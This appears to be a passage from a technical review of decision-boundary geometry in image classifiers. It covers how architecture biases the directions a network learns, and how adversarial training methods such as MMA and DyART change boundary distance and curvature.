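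In a real network, convolutional layers usually come before pooling. They could filter out the interfering noise first, so the loss of information isn't inevitable. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show that pooling can still slow down training. They analyze a linear network in which a trainable filter precedes pooling, so that the best achievable accuracy is the same for every frequency. Let $m_\ell$ be the factor by which the pooling filter multiplies frequency $\ell$. The training loss then curves in proportion to $\varepsilon^2 m_\ell^2$ along the weight that the network needs to adjust, and by up to $\sigma^2 \max_k m_k^2$ along the weights that respond to noise. The ratio between the two is

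$$\zeta(\ell) = \frac{\varepsilon^2 m_\ell^2}{\sigma^2 \max_k m_k^2}.$$

Gradient descent must take steps small enough for the most curved direction, so it learns slowly when $\zeta$ is small. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, $\zeta$ is 4 at the frequency that pooling passes best and 0.04 at a frequency that it passes with a tenth of the amplitude.

### Ranking directions before training

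Testing an architecture on thousands of synthetic datasets takes too long, and the Fourier basis may not match its bias. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues therefore define an architecture's neural anisotropy directions (NADs) as a set of perpendicular unit vectors, ordered by how readily the network separates data along each one. They estimate them without any training:

1. Draw random initial weights $\theta$ for the network.
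2. At a fixed input, measure the slope of the output $f_\theta$ along each pixel.
3. Repeat this for many random draws of the weights.
4. Apply principal component analysis to the resulting gradients.

The directions are the eigenvectors of the matrix

$$C = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\nabla_x f_\theta\, \nabla_x f_\theta^\top\big],$$

ordered from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. For a unit vector $v$, the number $v^\top C v$ is the mean squared slope along $v$ over random initial weights.

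To justify this ranking, they consider separating two points, $x$ and $x + v$. They bound how fast a small change in the weights can increase the squared difference between the outputs, and this bound shrinks as $v^\top C v$ shrinks. A small $v^\top C v$ therefore implies slow learning at the start, but a large one doesn't guarantee fast learning. The bound also involves second derivatives with respect to weights and inputs. These gave similar directions but were numerically unstable.

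Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues got meaningful directions only when they measured slopes over a step of length 100 instead of computing exact derivatives, and the reason remains unexplained. This step is about as long as the noise in their synthetic images, so the ranking of directions describes how the output changes over long distances, while the theory is about its local slope.

For logistic regression, and for a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, $C$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, so neither architecture favours any direction. Convolutional networks have distinctive rankings of directions. The leading directions for ResNet-18 look like combs of isolated spikes in the frequency domain, and those for DenseNet-121 don't run in order from low to high frequency.

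On synthetic datasets aligned with these directions, test accuracy fell steadily from the top of the ranking to the bottom. It fell earlier and more steeply for architectures whose eigenvalues decayed quickly. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out that ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which do best on datasets such as ImageNet, had the strongest bias. A fully connected network with three hidden layers generalized perfectly in every direction.

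### Checks on CIFAR-10

To test whether the ranking matters for photographs, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues added an artificial class marker to every CIFAR-10 training image. They set the image's component along a chosen direction to +0.05 or −0.05. One direction can distinguish only two of the ten classes, so they used two consecutive directions from the ranking in each of the three colour channels. The test images had no markers.

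A ResNet-18 had very low test accuracy when the markers were at the top of the ranking, so it must have relied on them and used little of the real class information. It generalized almost perfectly when the markers were at the bottom. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that the network fits the training data with the highest-ranked directions that suffice and does not use useful lower-ranked features.

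They also reversed CIFAR-10 images in the new basis, as they had in the frequency experiments. This again rotates the data without losing information. Convolutional networks still fitted the training images almost perfectly, but their test accuracy was much lower. Reversing the cosine frequencies had lowered the accuracy of similar networks by only one or two percentage points. The two reversals aren't equivalent, because the ranked directions don't follow frequency order. A random rotation would be a useful control, since any rotation that scrambles neighbouring pixels might harm a convolutional network.

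### From what a network learns to where its boundary lies

These experiments measure accuracy, not distance to the boundary. The slope of $F$ links the two, because the one-step estimate of the distance along a direction is $|F|$ divided by the slope along it. If a network uses a direction to separate the classes, $F$ must change along that direction, which brings the boundary close. If $F = 2$ and the slope along a direction is only 0.02, the estimate is 100, which is longer than the diagonal of the cube that contains all CIFAR-10 images.

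The experiments show that slopes before training differ by direction, and that networks learn class information more readily where the slopes are steep. To first order, a steep slope implies a nearby boundary, and the earlier results on synthetic data with one informative direction in a hundred are consistent with this. But Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues didn't measure distances along the ranked directions, so the claim that networks trained on photographs have closer boundaries along the directions their architecture favours is an inference. Architecture can't fully explain the pattern of distances, because reversing the frequencies of MNIST and ImageNet images reversed the pattern even though the architecture stayed the same.

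*Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2024) provides more direct evidence by examining the boundary itself. In its synthetic task, two classes lie on concentric circles in a plane, with noise in all other dimensions, so the ideal boundary within the plane is a circle. When both axes of the plane were among ResNet-18's favoured directions, its boundary was circular in repeated training runs. When one axis was not, the network missed the class information along that axis and fitted noise instead. On randomly oriented planes, ResNet-18 rarely generalized, while fully connected networks generalized in any orientation. For this task, the architecture determines where training can place the boundary.

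Movahedi and colleagues also conjecture that, at the start of training, $C$ changes in proportion to $CSC$, where $S$ is the covariance of the training images. If $C$ and $S$ have the same eigenvectors, with eigenvalues $c$ and $s$ along some direction, the change there is proportional to $c^2 s$. If the initial squared slope is a tenth as large and the variance in the data is the same, the change is therefore a hundred times slower. They prove the conjecture for wide linear convolutional networks with one hidden layer, global average pooling and squared-error loss. For wide fully connected networks with one hidden layer, they prove that the change follows $S$ alone when the input dimension is large.

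Movahedi and colleagues also conjecture that slopes stay almost the same throughout training in directions where they were small at the start. In support, they trained networks on randomly labelled Gaussian data and found that the slopes changed much less when most of the data's variance was in unfavoured directions. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) describes this hypothesis as the claim that the neural anisotropy directions persist through training.

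### Vision transformers

Movahedi and colleagues included a vision transformer, a type of network that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues had left to future work. A vision transformer splits an image into patches and combines information from all of them at each layer. On a version of CIFAR-10 with two classes, animals and everything else, early changes in $C$ matched $CSC$ much better than $S$ for LeNet, ResNet-18 and the vision transformer. For a fully connected network, they matched $CSC$ and $S$ about equally well. The vision transformer therefore had a directional bias, as LeNet and ResNet-18 did.

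Movahedi and colleagues then relabelled CIFAR-10 images by their position along a single direction, using linear, quadratic and sinusoidal rules. For all three architectures, test accuracy was lower for directions further down the eigenvectors of $CSC$, and it fell sooner for the more complex rules. Part of this decline probably comes from the noise they added to the pixels before computing the labels, to imitate label noise. The noise was equally strong in all pixels of a channel, so it would determine most labels in directions where photographs hardly vary, and any architecture should do badly there.

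Movahedi and colleagues avoided this problem with synthetic data that networks could separate using either a flat boundary along one direction or a curved boundary in a plane of favoured directions. The networks used the flat boundary when its direction was favoured, but relied increasingly on the curved one as the researchers moved the flat boundary's direction down the ranking. A general tendency to learn simple rules first can't explain this shift.

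The comparison between transformers and convolutional networks is limited. In the relabelling experiment, Movahedi and colleagues chose learning rates and training lengths so that every network fitted its training labels perfectly, which means the training recipes weren't matched. In the CIFAR experiments, they removed the normalization layers that standard versions of ResNet-18 and the vision transformer include. Because they measured slopes and accuracy, their results don't establish which architecture has the closer boundary at a given frequency.

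### How much boundaries differ between training runs

Training the same architecture twice on the same data also gives two different boundaries. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) notes that two networks with the same test accuracy can disagree on individual test images. It lists the random initial weights, the order of the training batches, data sampling and parallel computation as major sources of randomness. A difference between the boundaries of two architectures is therefore meaningful only if it exceeds the difference between runs of the same architecture.

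Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, compared pictures of decision regions. Changing the architecture visibly changed the boundaries, while repeated runs of one architecture gave strongly similar ones, especially for wide networks. Reproducibility varied with width, and very narrow and very wide networks both had highly reproducible boundaries and relatively few decision regions. These results are evidence that architecture affects the boundary on real images, but regions that look similar in a picture may have different boundary distances in the thousands of directions the picture leaves out.

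### ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70

Paiton and colleagues compared two residual networks on CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16. After normal training, the two differed little in their distance to the boundary or in how that distance grew over successive perpendicular directions. After adversarial training, the boundary was farther away for the WideResNet than for ResNet-50. The two architectures had largely consistent curvature profiles.

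Both differences in distance were much smaller than the effect of adversarial training. For ResNet-50, none of the 100 images were more than 0.5 from the nearest boundary after normal training, but 72 were after adversarial training. Paiton and colleagues conclude that the training method matters far more than the architecture.

The training recipes weren't matched, so the comparison doesn't isolate architecture. Paiton and colleagues attribute the larger gap between the adversarially trained networks more to their training settings than to their architectures. They also trained each CIFAR-10 network only once. They justify this with MNIST, where the distance for a single image varied less across five training runs than distances varied across images within one run. That is a weak check, because differences between images can be much larger than differences between architectures.

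The variety of rival classes near an image is a partial exception. Paiton and colleagues measured it by entropy, which is higher when the nearby boundaries lead to a more even mix of classes. Averaged over the ten classes, entropy was 1.52 after normal training and 1.70 after adversarial training for ResNet-50, and 1.59 and 1.66 for the WideResNet. The WideResNet's increase of 0.07 is no larger than the difference between the two normally trained architectures. With ten images per class and one training run each, differences this small could be due to chance.

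### Why average distances can hide a directional bias

Two networks can have the same distance to the boundary even if they rely on different directions. For example, suppose two affine classifiers have perpendicular weight vectors of norm 20. If $F = 2$ at the input for both, both boundaries are at distance 0.1, but moving the input along the first classifier's weight vector never reaches the second classifier's boundary. A synthetic dataset with its class information along one of these directions would reveal this difference.

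The synthetic datasets also make the bias as harmful as possible, because they have only one informative direction and researchers can put it where the architecture learns most slowly. Photographs contain class information in many directions, so a network can do well using only those that its architecture favours. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that years of development on standard image benchmarks have produced architectures whose biases suit such images. Two successful architectures may therefore both find enough class information, and place their boundaries at similar distances, even if they use different parts of it.

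The choice of networks also matters. On synthetic data, the sharpest contrast was between convolutional and fully connected networks, but ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70-16 are both residual convolutional networks. To detect a directional bias in trained CIFAR-10 networks, researchers could measure the distance to each network's boundary along the directions the other network favours, using matched training recipes and several runs per architecture.

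## What adversarial training does to the boundary

For a typical CIFAR-10 image, adversarial training puts the boundary about seven times farther away than normal training does. Paiton and colleagues measured this on two ResNet-50 networks, one trained normally and one trained adversarially with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.5. The table gives each network's accuracy under the shortest perturbations found, up to the size in the left column. The last two columns give the number of test images, out of 100, whose boundary is farther away than that size, calculated from the accuracies as before.

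| Perturbation size | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, adversarial | Images with a farther boundary, normal | Images with a farther boundary, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 90.8% | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 86.3% | 54 | 95 |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 79.9% | 2 | 88 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 65.4% | 0 | 72 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 36.3% | 0 | 40 |
| 2.0 | 0% | 2.7% | 0 | 3 |

Interpolating between the rows gives median distances of about 0.1 for the normally trained network and 0.8 for the adversarially trained one. These are rough estimates, because the rows are far apart and there are only 100 images. (The paper's abstract lists distance among the quantities that adversarial training reduces, but the data and the main text show an increase.)

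After adversarial training, the distances to the boundary are scattered around 0.5, the perturbation size used in training. The boundary is less than 0.5 away for 28 of the 100 images and more than 1.0 away for 40.

The boundary also moved away in the later perpendicular directions. By the same interpolation, the median distance in the tenth direction is about 0.17 after normal training and 1.5 after adversarial training. For the adversarially trained network, perturbations become noticeable to people at around the twentieth direction, compared with beyond the fiftieth for the normally trained one. They also look more meaningful. In one example, a boat misclassified as a car has wheel-like shapes. However, a perturbation's length is a poor guide to its visibility. One ship could pass for a car after a perturbation of length 1.12, while a horse was still clearly a horse after one of length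 1.2.

On MNIST, about 2% of images were at a distance of more than 2 from the boundary after normal training, compared with 70% after adversarial training. The two MNIST networks had almost the same accuracy on unperturbed images (98.6%), but on CIFAR-10 the adversarially trained network was 4.4 points less accurate.

### Flatter boundaries

Paiton and colleagues also found that the adversarially trained network had a flatter boundary. Its principal curvatures were closer to zero, both at the boundary points near each image and at points between pairs of test images. The change was larger near the images. The two networks' curvatures differed less in random subspaces than in adversarial ones, as would be expected if most of the flattening happens in a few strongly curved directions that random subspaces mostly miss.

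Some of this flattening follows from the greater distance. No principal curvature at the nearest boundary point can exceed $1/\Delta$, which limits positive (inward) curvature to about 9 at the normally trained network's median distance and 1.2 at the adversarially trained network's.

Stretching the space around an image uniformly by a factor of 7.5 multiplies every distance from the image by 7.5 and divides every curvature by 7.5, but the boundary keeps its shape. To tell whether the shape has changed, researchers would have to compare the product of curvature and distance, $\kappa\Delta$, which stays the same under a uniform stretch, but the published comparison covers only curvature.

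Two findings suggest that the limit of $1/\Delta$ isn't the whole explanation. The normally trained network's average curvature was more negative, and the limit doesn't apply to negative curvature. Adversarial training also flattened the boundary at points between pairs of test images, where the limit doesn't apply either.

The results on MNIST were less uniform. Curvatures were generally larger on CIFAR-10, but the adversarially trained network's boundary was more curved within adversarial subspaces on MNIST.

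### Which classes are nearby

Paiton and colleagues measured the mix of classes near each image by its entropy and found a higher average after adversarial training. This is evidence that adversarial training does more than move the boundary outwards, because a uniform stretch would leave the same classes around each image.

The average hides large differences between classes. In ResNet-50, entropy rose most for deer, from 1.41 to 1.98, but fell for birds (1.72 to 1.59) and ships (1.74 to 1.39). In the WideResNet, it fell for four of the ten classes: cars, birds, cats and ships. Entropy for cats rose from 1.56 to 1.97 in ResNet-50 but fell from 1.53 to 1.41 in the WideResNet.

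In a normally trained network, the nearest competing classes are more often the same few. Paiton and colleagues interpret the more even mix after adversarial training as a weaker link between how close classes are and how similar they are in meaning. The sample is small, so the results for single classes are weak evidence.

### How an update moves the boundary

Adversarial training changes the weights to lower the loss at perturbed images, and the boundary moves as a result. The training objective has no term for the distance to the boundary. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) derived how fast the boundary moves relative to a given image.

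Let $F$ be the correct class's score minus the highest rival score, and let $z$ be the boundary point nearest to a correctly classified image $x$. As the weights $\theta$ change at rate $\dot\theta$, the point $z$ moves so that $F$ stays at zero there:

$$\nabla_x F \cdot \dot z + \nabla_\theta F \cdot \dot\theta = 0.$$

The gradient $\nabla_x F$ at $z$ points straight back towards the image, so the distance $\Delta$ grows at the rate $-\nabla_x F \cdot \dot z / \|\nabla_x F\|_2$. Substituting the first equation gives

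$$\frac{d\Delta}{dt} = \frac{\nabla_\theta F(z) \cdot \dot\theta}{\|\nabla_x F(z)\|_2}.$$

For the maximum norm, the denominator is the sum of the absolute slopes instead. The boundary moves away from the image when the update raises $F$ at $z$, and it moves farther where $F$ is less steep.

One update can move the boundary away from some images and towards others. In the affine example, raising $b$ by 0.2 increases the distance of the input with $F = 2$ from 0.1 to 0.11, but reduces the distance of an input of the other class, on the opposite side of the boundary, from 0.1 to 0.09. An update can also tilt the boundary away from one image and towards another of the same class.

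Images whose perturbed copies the network misclassifies have the most influence on its weights. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss changes with $F$ at a rate of $-(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. Suppose the training size is 0.3, so the worst perturbation in the affine example lowers $F$ by 6. An image at distance 0.1 then ends up at $F = -4$, where $1-p$ is 0.98, while an image at distance 0.5 ends up at $F = 4$, where $1-p$ is 0.018. The closer image counts about 55 times as much, but many other images that move the boundary the other way can still outweigh it.

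Xu and colleagues measured how often a step of adversarial training moves the boundary closer to an image. They took two partly trained ResNet-18 networks, one trained normally and one adversarially, and applied a single step of adversarial training to each on a batch of CIFAR-10 images. Among the correctly classified images in that batch whose maximum-norm distance to the boundary was below 8/255, the boundary moved closer to 28.8% in the normally trained network and 29.4% in the adversarially trained one.

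This count of images covers only one training step and doesn't reflect how far the boundary moved. The boundary may move toward an image in one step and away from it in the next, so researchers have to follow images through training to find out whether some stay close to it.

### Images that adversarial training leaves behind

In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) tracked the distance from 500 CIFAR-10 training images to the decision boundary, using a 1,000-step DDN attack after every epoch. At first, nearly all the distances were close to zero. Adversarial training with Euclidean perturbations of size 2.5 raised the average, and some distances ended up above 2.5. But 37.8% of the images still had distances below 0.05 at the end. This share includes misclassified images, which count as having zero distance.

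*Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (Wu and Yu, 2019) reports that normal training, by contrast, raises the smallest distance to the decision boundary, which helps accuracy, but lowers the average distance.

Ding and colleagues explain the neglected images by comparing the training size $\varepsilon$ with each image's current distance. Suppose an update lowers the highest loss within $\varepsilon$ of an image, with the loss measured as $-F$. What this does to the boundary depends on which is larger:

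- If $\varepsilon$ equals the distance, the worst point lies on the boundary, and lowering its loss moves the boundary away.
- If $\varepsilon$ is smaller, the update pushes out a surface of constant $F$ that lies between the image and the boundary. This raises a lower bound on the distance.
- If $\varepsilon$ is larger, the update pushes out a surface beyond the boundary. This raises only an upper bound, so the boundary itself can move closer.

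For example, suppose $F = 2 - 20t$ at distance $t$ along the shortest path from an image to the boundary, so the boundary is at $t = 0.1$. An update changes this to $F = 1 - 15t$, which moves the boundary closer, to about 0.067. With a training perturbation size of 0.3, the update still improves the adversarial training objective, because the worst value of $F$ rises from −4 to −3.5. With a perturbation size of 0.1, the same update makes the objective worse, because the worst value falls from 0 to −0.5.

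Adversarial training can improve the worst value within the training size while moving the boundary closer. At a training size of 0.05, an update to $F = 3 - 36t$ raises the worst value from 1 to 1.2 but moves the boundary from 0.1 to 0.083. A positive worst value only gives a lower bound on the boundary's distance, which here is guaranteed to be more than 0.05.

The theory suggests that starting with a large $\varepsilon$ is a mistake, because all the distances are small at first. Ding and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with maximum-norm perturbations. The table gives percent accuracy under attacks of various sizes, measured in brightness steps out of 255. The last row shows their own method.

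| Training | Unperturbed | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size 8 | 85.1 | 67.7 | 46.5 | 12.3 | 1.6 |
| Fixed size 16 | 68.9 | 58.0 | 46.1 | 22.7 | 7.0 |
| Fixed size 24 | 10.9 | 10.6 | 10.3 | 10.0 | 9.7 |
| Size rising from 0 to 24 | 58.4 | 49.1 | 41.1 | 23.8 | 9.7 |
| MMA, threshold 32 | 84.4 | 64.8 | 47.2 | 18.9 | 4.8 |

Training at a fixed size of 24 left accuracy at the level of guessing, whereas raising the size gradually over 50 epochs worked. This result fits the theory but doesn't rule out other explanations, since starting with an easier version of a task often helps training for other reasons.

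The rows also show that training with perturbations of size 16 instead of 8 moves the boundary farther from some images and past others. The share of images that withstand perturbations of size 16 nearly doubles, but the network misclassifies 16% more of the unperturbed images.

### Excess margins

Cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so an image still contributes a small gradient even when its distance to the boundary is far larger than the perturbation size used in training. Adversarial training can therefore keep pushing the boundary away from images that are already safe. *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off* (Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2022) reports that adversarial training increases distances unnecessarily along certain adversarial directions and that this lowers accuracy.

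Moving a boundary away from one class brings it closer to the other. If two images of different classes are 1.0 apart, a boundary halfway between them is 0.5 from each. Moving it to 0.8 from the first puts it 0.2 from the second, and other images of the second class may end up on the wrong side.

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli add "helper" examples to training to limit excessive margins, and report a notable gain in accuracy without a loss of robustness. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) links the problem to the perturbation size $\varepsilon$ used in training. As $\varepsilon$ grows, more examples have excessive margins, especially those near the boundary, and the boundary cuts into regions that contain natural images of other classes.

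This could explain part of the drop in accuracy on unperturbed images. But a large distance is excessive only if a network with a smaller one could classify more images correctly and still resist perturbations of the intended size.

### Training on the distance itself

MMA (max-margin adversarial) training gives each image its own perturbation size. For a correctly classified image, it searches for the nearest boundary point and lowers the cross-entropy loss there, which moves the boundary away from the image. It does not do this for images already farther from the boundary than a set threshold. For misclassified images, it lowers the loss at the original image. In the experiment with 500 tracked images, 20.4% were within 0.05 of the boundary after MMA training, compared with 37.8% after standard adversarial training.

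The method needs the nearest boundary point, which Ding and colleagues approximate by running projected gradient descent and then searching along the direction it found. When they trained with the margin term alone, the loss became so flat around the images that projected gradient descent worked poorly. They fixed this by adding the ordinary loss on unperturbed images, with a weight of one third.

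Xu and colleagues object that MMA doesn't follow the true gradient of the distance, because it treats the factor $1/\|\nabla_x F\|$ as a constant. Their own method, DyART (dynamics-aware robust training), keeps this factor. It also assigns each correctly classified image a cost that falls as its distance $R$ grows:

$$h(R) = \frac{1}{\alpha} e^{-\alpha R} \quad \text{for } R < r_0, \qquad h(R) = 0 \quad \text{otherwise}.$$

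Finding the nearest boundary point exactly requires a gradient for every rival class. DyART replaces the highest rival score with a smooth approximation that combines all the rivals, so it needs only one gradient per step. This "soft" boundary is always at least as close to the image as the real one, so the distance to it is a lower bound on the real distance, and DyART trains the network to increase that bound. The first ten epochs use normal training because the loss on boundary distance applies only to images that the network already classifies correctly.

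In the one-step experiment on the normally trained network, the boundary approached 29.2% of the images with distances below 4/255, and DyART reduced that share to 15.3%. The table gives accuracy in percent for WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues tested them with AutoAttack, a standard combination of two versions of APGD, a version of FAB, and an attack that uses no gradients.

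| Training | Unperturbed | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 85.7 | 71.2 | 53.2 | 16.1 |
| TRADES | 82.9 | 70.7 | 54.3 | 21.6 |
| MMA | 83.2 | 64.4 | 44.0 | 13.8 |
| DyART | 85.6 | 71.7 | 54.7 | 20.8 |

In the DyART paper, DyART gains 1.5 points over standard adversarial training at a perturbation size of 8/255 and 4.7 points at 16/255, while MMA does worse than standard adversarial training at every size. In the MMA paper, MMA has a slight advantage over standard adversarial training at 8/255. The two papers use different networks and training recipes, and each paper's results favour its own method, so neither comparison settles how good MMA is.

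Xu and colleagues attribute DyART's advantage partly to its prioritizing small distances, but at their CIFAR-10 settings this priority is slight. With $\alpha = 3$ and $r_0 = 16/255$, the slope of $h$ is 1 for an image on the boundary and $e^{-0.19} = 0.83$ for one at the cutoff. The closest images therefore count at most 21% more than the farthest ones included, before the factor $1/\|\nabla_x F\|$ is applied. The cutoff and the more accurate gradient may contribute more to the advantage.

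### A simple margin loss against DyART

*Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) examines which parts of DyART matter. It starts from the simpler margin loss of Elsayed and colleagues, which penalizes every image whose one-step distance estimate falls below a set value, and adds parts of DyART: initial normal training, the exponential cost, a FAB search in place of the one-step estimate, and the soft boundary. All the networks were VGG-16s trained on CIFAR-10.

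The table gives accuracy in percent, with attacks limited to 8/255 in the maximum norm. Each row gives results for the version that did best under APGD with the cross-entropy loss, a weaker test than AutoAttack. The exponential cost has a weight of 1,000.

| Training | Unperturbed | APGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 89.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Simple margin loss | 87.4 | 14.3 | 0 |
| With initial normal training | 86.4 | 27.6 | 0 |
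| With initial normal training and exponential cost | 83.6 | 49.3 | 0.1 |
| With FAB search | 85.2 | 5.4 | 0 |
| With FAB search and soft boundary | 85.3 | 25.7 | 0 |
| DyART | 72.8 | 33.5 | 33.2 |

The simple loss with an exponential cost function beats DyART by 16 points when APGD is the only attack. DyART does better under AutoAttack, which fools the other network on almost every image but leaves DyART's accuracy almost the same as under APGD.

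Brooks and colleagues conclude that initial normal training and the exponential cost greatly improve robustness, but they base this on the APGD results. Under AutoAttack, only DyART is robust. They suspect that its more accurate gradient is the reason. This is plausible but untested, because no version of the simple loss had all of DyART's other parts at once.

The simple loss also has a flaw that could produce false robustness. To save computation, training treats the slope in the one-step estimate as a constant, so the gradient is computed as if a larger $F$ meant a larger distance, even if the boundary hasn't moved. Training may therefore inflate the scores until the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is too small for APGD to use. Brooks and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

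The reported results are robust accuracies, not measured distances to the boundary, but robust accuracy limits what those distances can be. Under APGD, about half of all test images appear to be more than 8/255 from the boundary of the network with the exponential cost, but AutoAttack shows that at most about one in a thousand are.

### Other norms, sizes and networks

Adversarial training increases the distance to the boundary in the norm used for training, but may barely change it in another norm. Take two affine classifiers with $F = 2$ and $\|w\|_2 = 20$, which gives both a Euclidean distance of 0.1. The maximum-norm distance is 0.0018 if the weights are spread evenly over all 3,072 input coordinates, and 0.1 if a single coordinate carries all the weight. Training against maximum-norm perturbations therefore favors the second classifier over the first, although their Euclidean distances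 are equal.

Gains in one norm often carry over to another to some extent. On MNIST, Mickisch and colleagues found that maximum-norm training nearly doubled the Euclidean distance to the boundary. But Paiton and colleagues studied CIFAR-10 networks trained at a single perturbation size, 0.5, and used Euclidean distance throughout, so their sevenfold increase and flatter boundaries may not hold for the more common training at 8/255 in the maximum norm.

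Additional training images from a generative model raised DyART's accuracy at 8/255 from 54.7% to 63.9%, and its accuracy on unperturbed images from 85.6% to 93.7%. That is a much larger gain than DyART's 1.5 points over standard adversarial training. The most robust network in the study by Paiton and colleagues is a WideResNet-70-16 from 2020, so their curvature measurements provide little evidence about networks trained with newer methods and more data.

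### Does a flat boundary make a network robust?

Paiton and colleagues report that vulnerability to adversarial perturbations rises with the curvature of the boundary. Their comparison can't establish that flatness causes robustness, because the networks with flatter boundaries are the ones trained to resist perturbations, and that training also moves the boundary farther from the inputs.

A flat boundary doesn't by itself make a classifier robust to small perturbations. An affine classifier has a flat boundary, but a perturbation of length 0.1 can still change its label. A curved boundary can also be far from an image. If the boundary is a sphere of radius 1 centred on the image, it bends inwards in every direction, but no perturbation shorter than 1 reaches it.

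Random noise and universal perturbations reach a boundary more easily if it curves inwards, so flattening the boundary could make the network more robust to them without changing its worst-case robustness. Robust accuracy measures only the worst case, so it wouldn't show this improvement.

Testing the causal claim requires an experiment that changes the boundary's curvature while holding its distance from the data fixed, or one that flattens the boundary without adversarial examples and then measures the distance. Penalizing the curvature of the training loss is close to such an experiment, but the loss surface and the boundary are different surfaces.

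Any such experiment would need strong attacks, since training can also make an attack fail without moving the boundary. The sevenfold increase is uncertain because it comes from a single search method, and AttackBench found that only the best attack implementations come close to the best known distances. On ImageNet, the increase was about fourfold when measured with DeepFool and ninefold with SuperDeepFool.

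## Linearity of the loss surface

Researchers often study the training loss around an image instead of the decision boundary, because they can compute the loss and its derivatives at the image without searching for a boundary point. Another reason is that adversarial training works directly on the loss. But a classifier can have a flat boundary without a nearly linear loss, or the reverse.

The affine example has a flat boundary but a curved loss. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is $L = \log(1 + e^{-F})$, where $F$ is the correct class's score minus the other's. Its second derivative with respect to $F$ is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the correct class's probability. At the input, $p(1-p) = 0.105$. Since $F$ changes by 20 per unit of distance along $w$, the second derivative of the loss in that direction is $0.105 \times 400 = 42$.

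This bend affects distance estimates. Linearizing $F$ at the input gives the exact distance to the boundary, 0.1. The loss is 0.127 at the input, with a slope of 2.38, and $\log 2 = 0.693$ at the boundary, so linearizing the loss gives a distance of $(0.693 - 0.127)/2.38 \approx 0.24$.

A confident classifier's loss can be nearly flat close to a curved boundary. Suppose the boundary is a sphere of radius 1, the input lies 0.1 inside it, and $F = 100(1 - \|x\|_2^2)$. Then $F = 19$ at the input, and the largest second derivative of the loss is about 0.0002, although the boundary has curvature 1.

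For two classes, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss has two parts:

$$\nabla^2 L = p(1-p)\,\nabla F\, \nabla F^\top - (1-p)\,H,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of $F$. The first part comes from the softmax and acts only along the gradient. The second part comes from the bending of $F$. Along directions perpendicular to the gradient only the second part remains, and dividing it by $\|\nabla L\|_2$ gives the curvature of the level surface of $F$. The loss Hessian at a boundary point therefore contains the boundary's curvature, but the usual loss measures use the Hessian at the image and don't remove the first part.

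### Three measures

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure the largest error of the first-order approximation within a ball $B(\varepsilon)$, in their case a maximum-norm ball:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\delta \in B(\varepsilon)} \big| L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta \cdot \nabla L(x) \big|.$$

They search for the maximum with 50 gradient steps, so they can underestimate it but not overestimate it. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) evaluates the error only at $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla L)$, the perturbation of a single-step attack. This takes less computation, but the error may be larger elsewhere in the ball.

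The second measure is the set of eigenvalues of $\nabla^2 L$ at the image. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) compute these eigenvalues with the same kind of finite difference that researchers use for the boundary curvature of rectified linear networks.

The third is gradient alignment, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, define as

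$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\eta}\big[\cos\big(\nabla L(x),\, \nabla L(x+\eta)\big)\big],$$

with every component of $\eta$ drawn uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. It takes two gradients per image and no search. The value is 1 if the loss is linear in the ball, and near 0 if gradients at nearby points are almost perpendicular.

The table applies all three to the affine example, with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and all weights of equal magnitude.

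| Scores multiplied by | Distance | Largest first-order error | Largest eigenvalue | Gradient alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 11.4 | 19.7 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 28.5 | 42 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 328 | 0.00008 | 1 |

Multiplying the scores by 10 makes the loss look much less linear by the first measure and almost perfectly linear by the second. Gradient alignment stays at 1 because the loss gradient always points along $-w$ and only its length changes. A single-step attack uses only the gradient's direction, so here it finds the exact worst perturbation even though the loss is strongly curved.

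### Before and after adversarial training

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues started with ResNet-18 networks trained normally on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, then trained them on DeepFool's adversarial examples for another 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN. They averaged the eigenvalues over 100 test images. Before the extra training, a few eigenvalues were large and most were close to zero. Afterwards, the large ones were much smaller. The paper shows this only in plots, but it gives figures for one consequence, which is that a single-step attack became nearly as effective as a 20-step attack. With perturbations of up to 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the original network classified 38.0% of images correctly under the single-step attack and 0.2% under the 20-step attack. After the extra training, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%.

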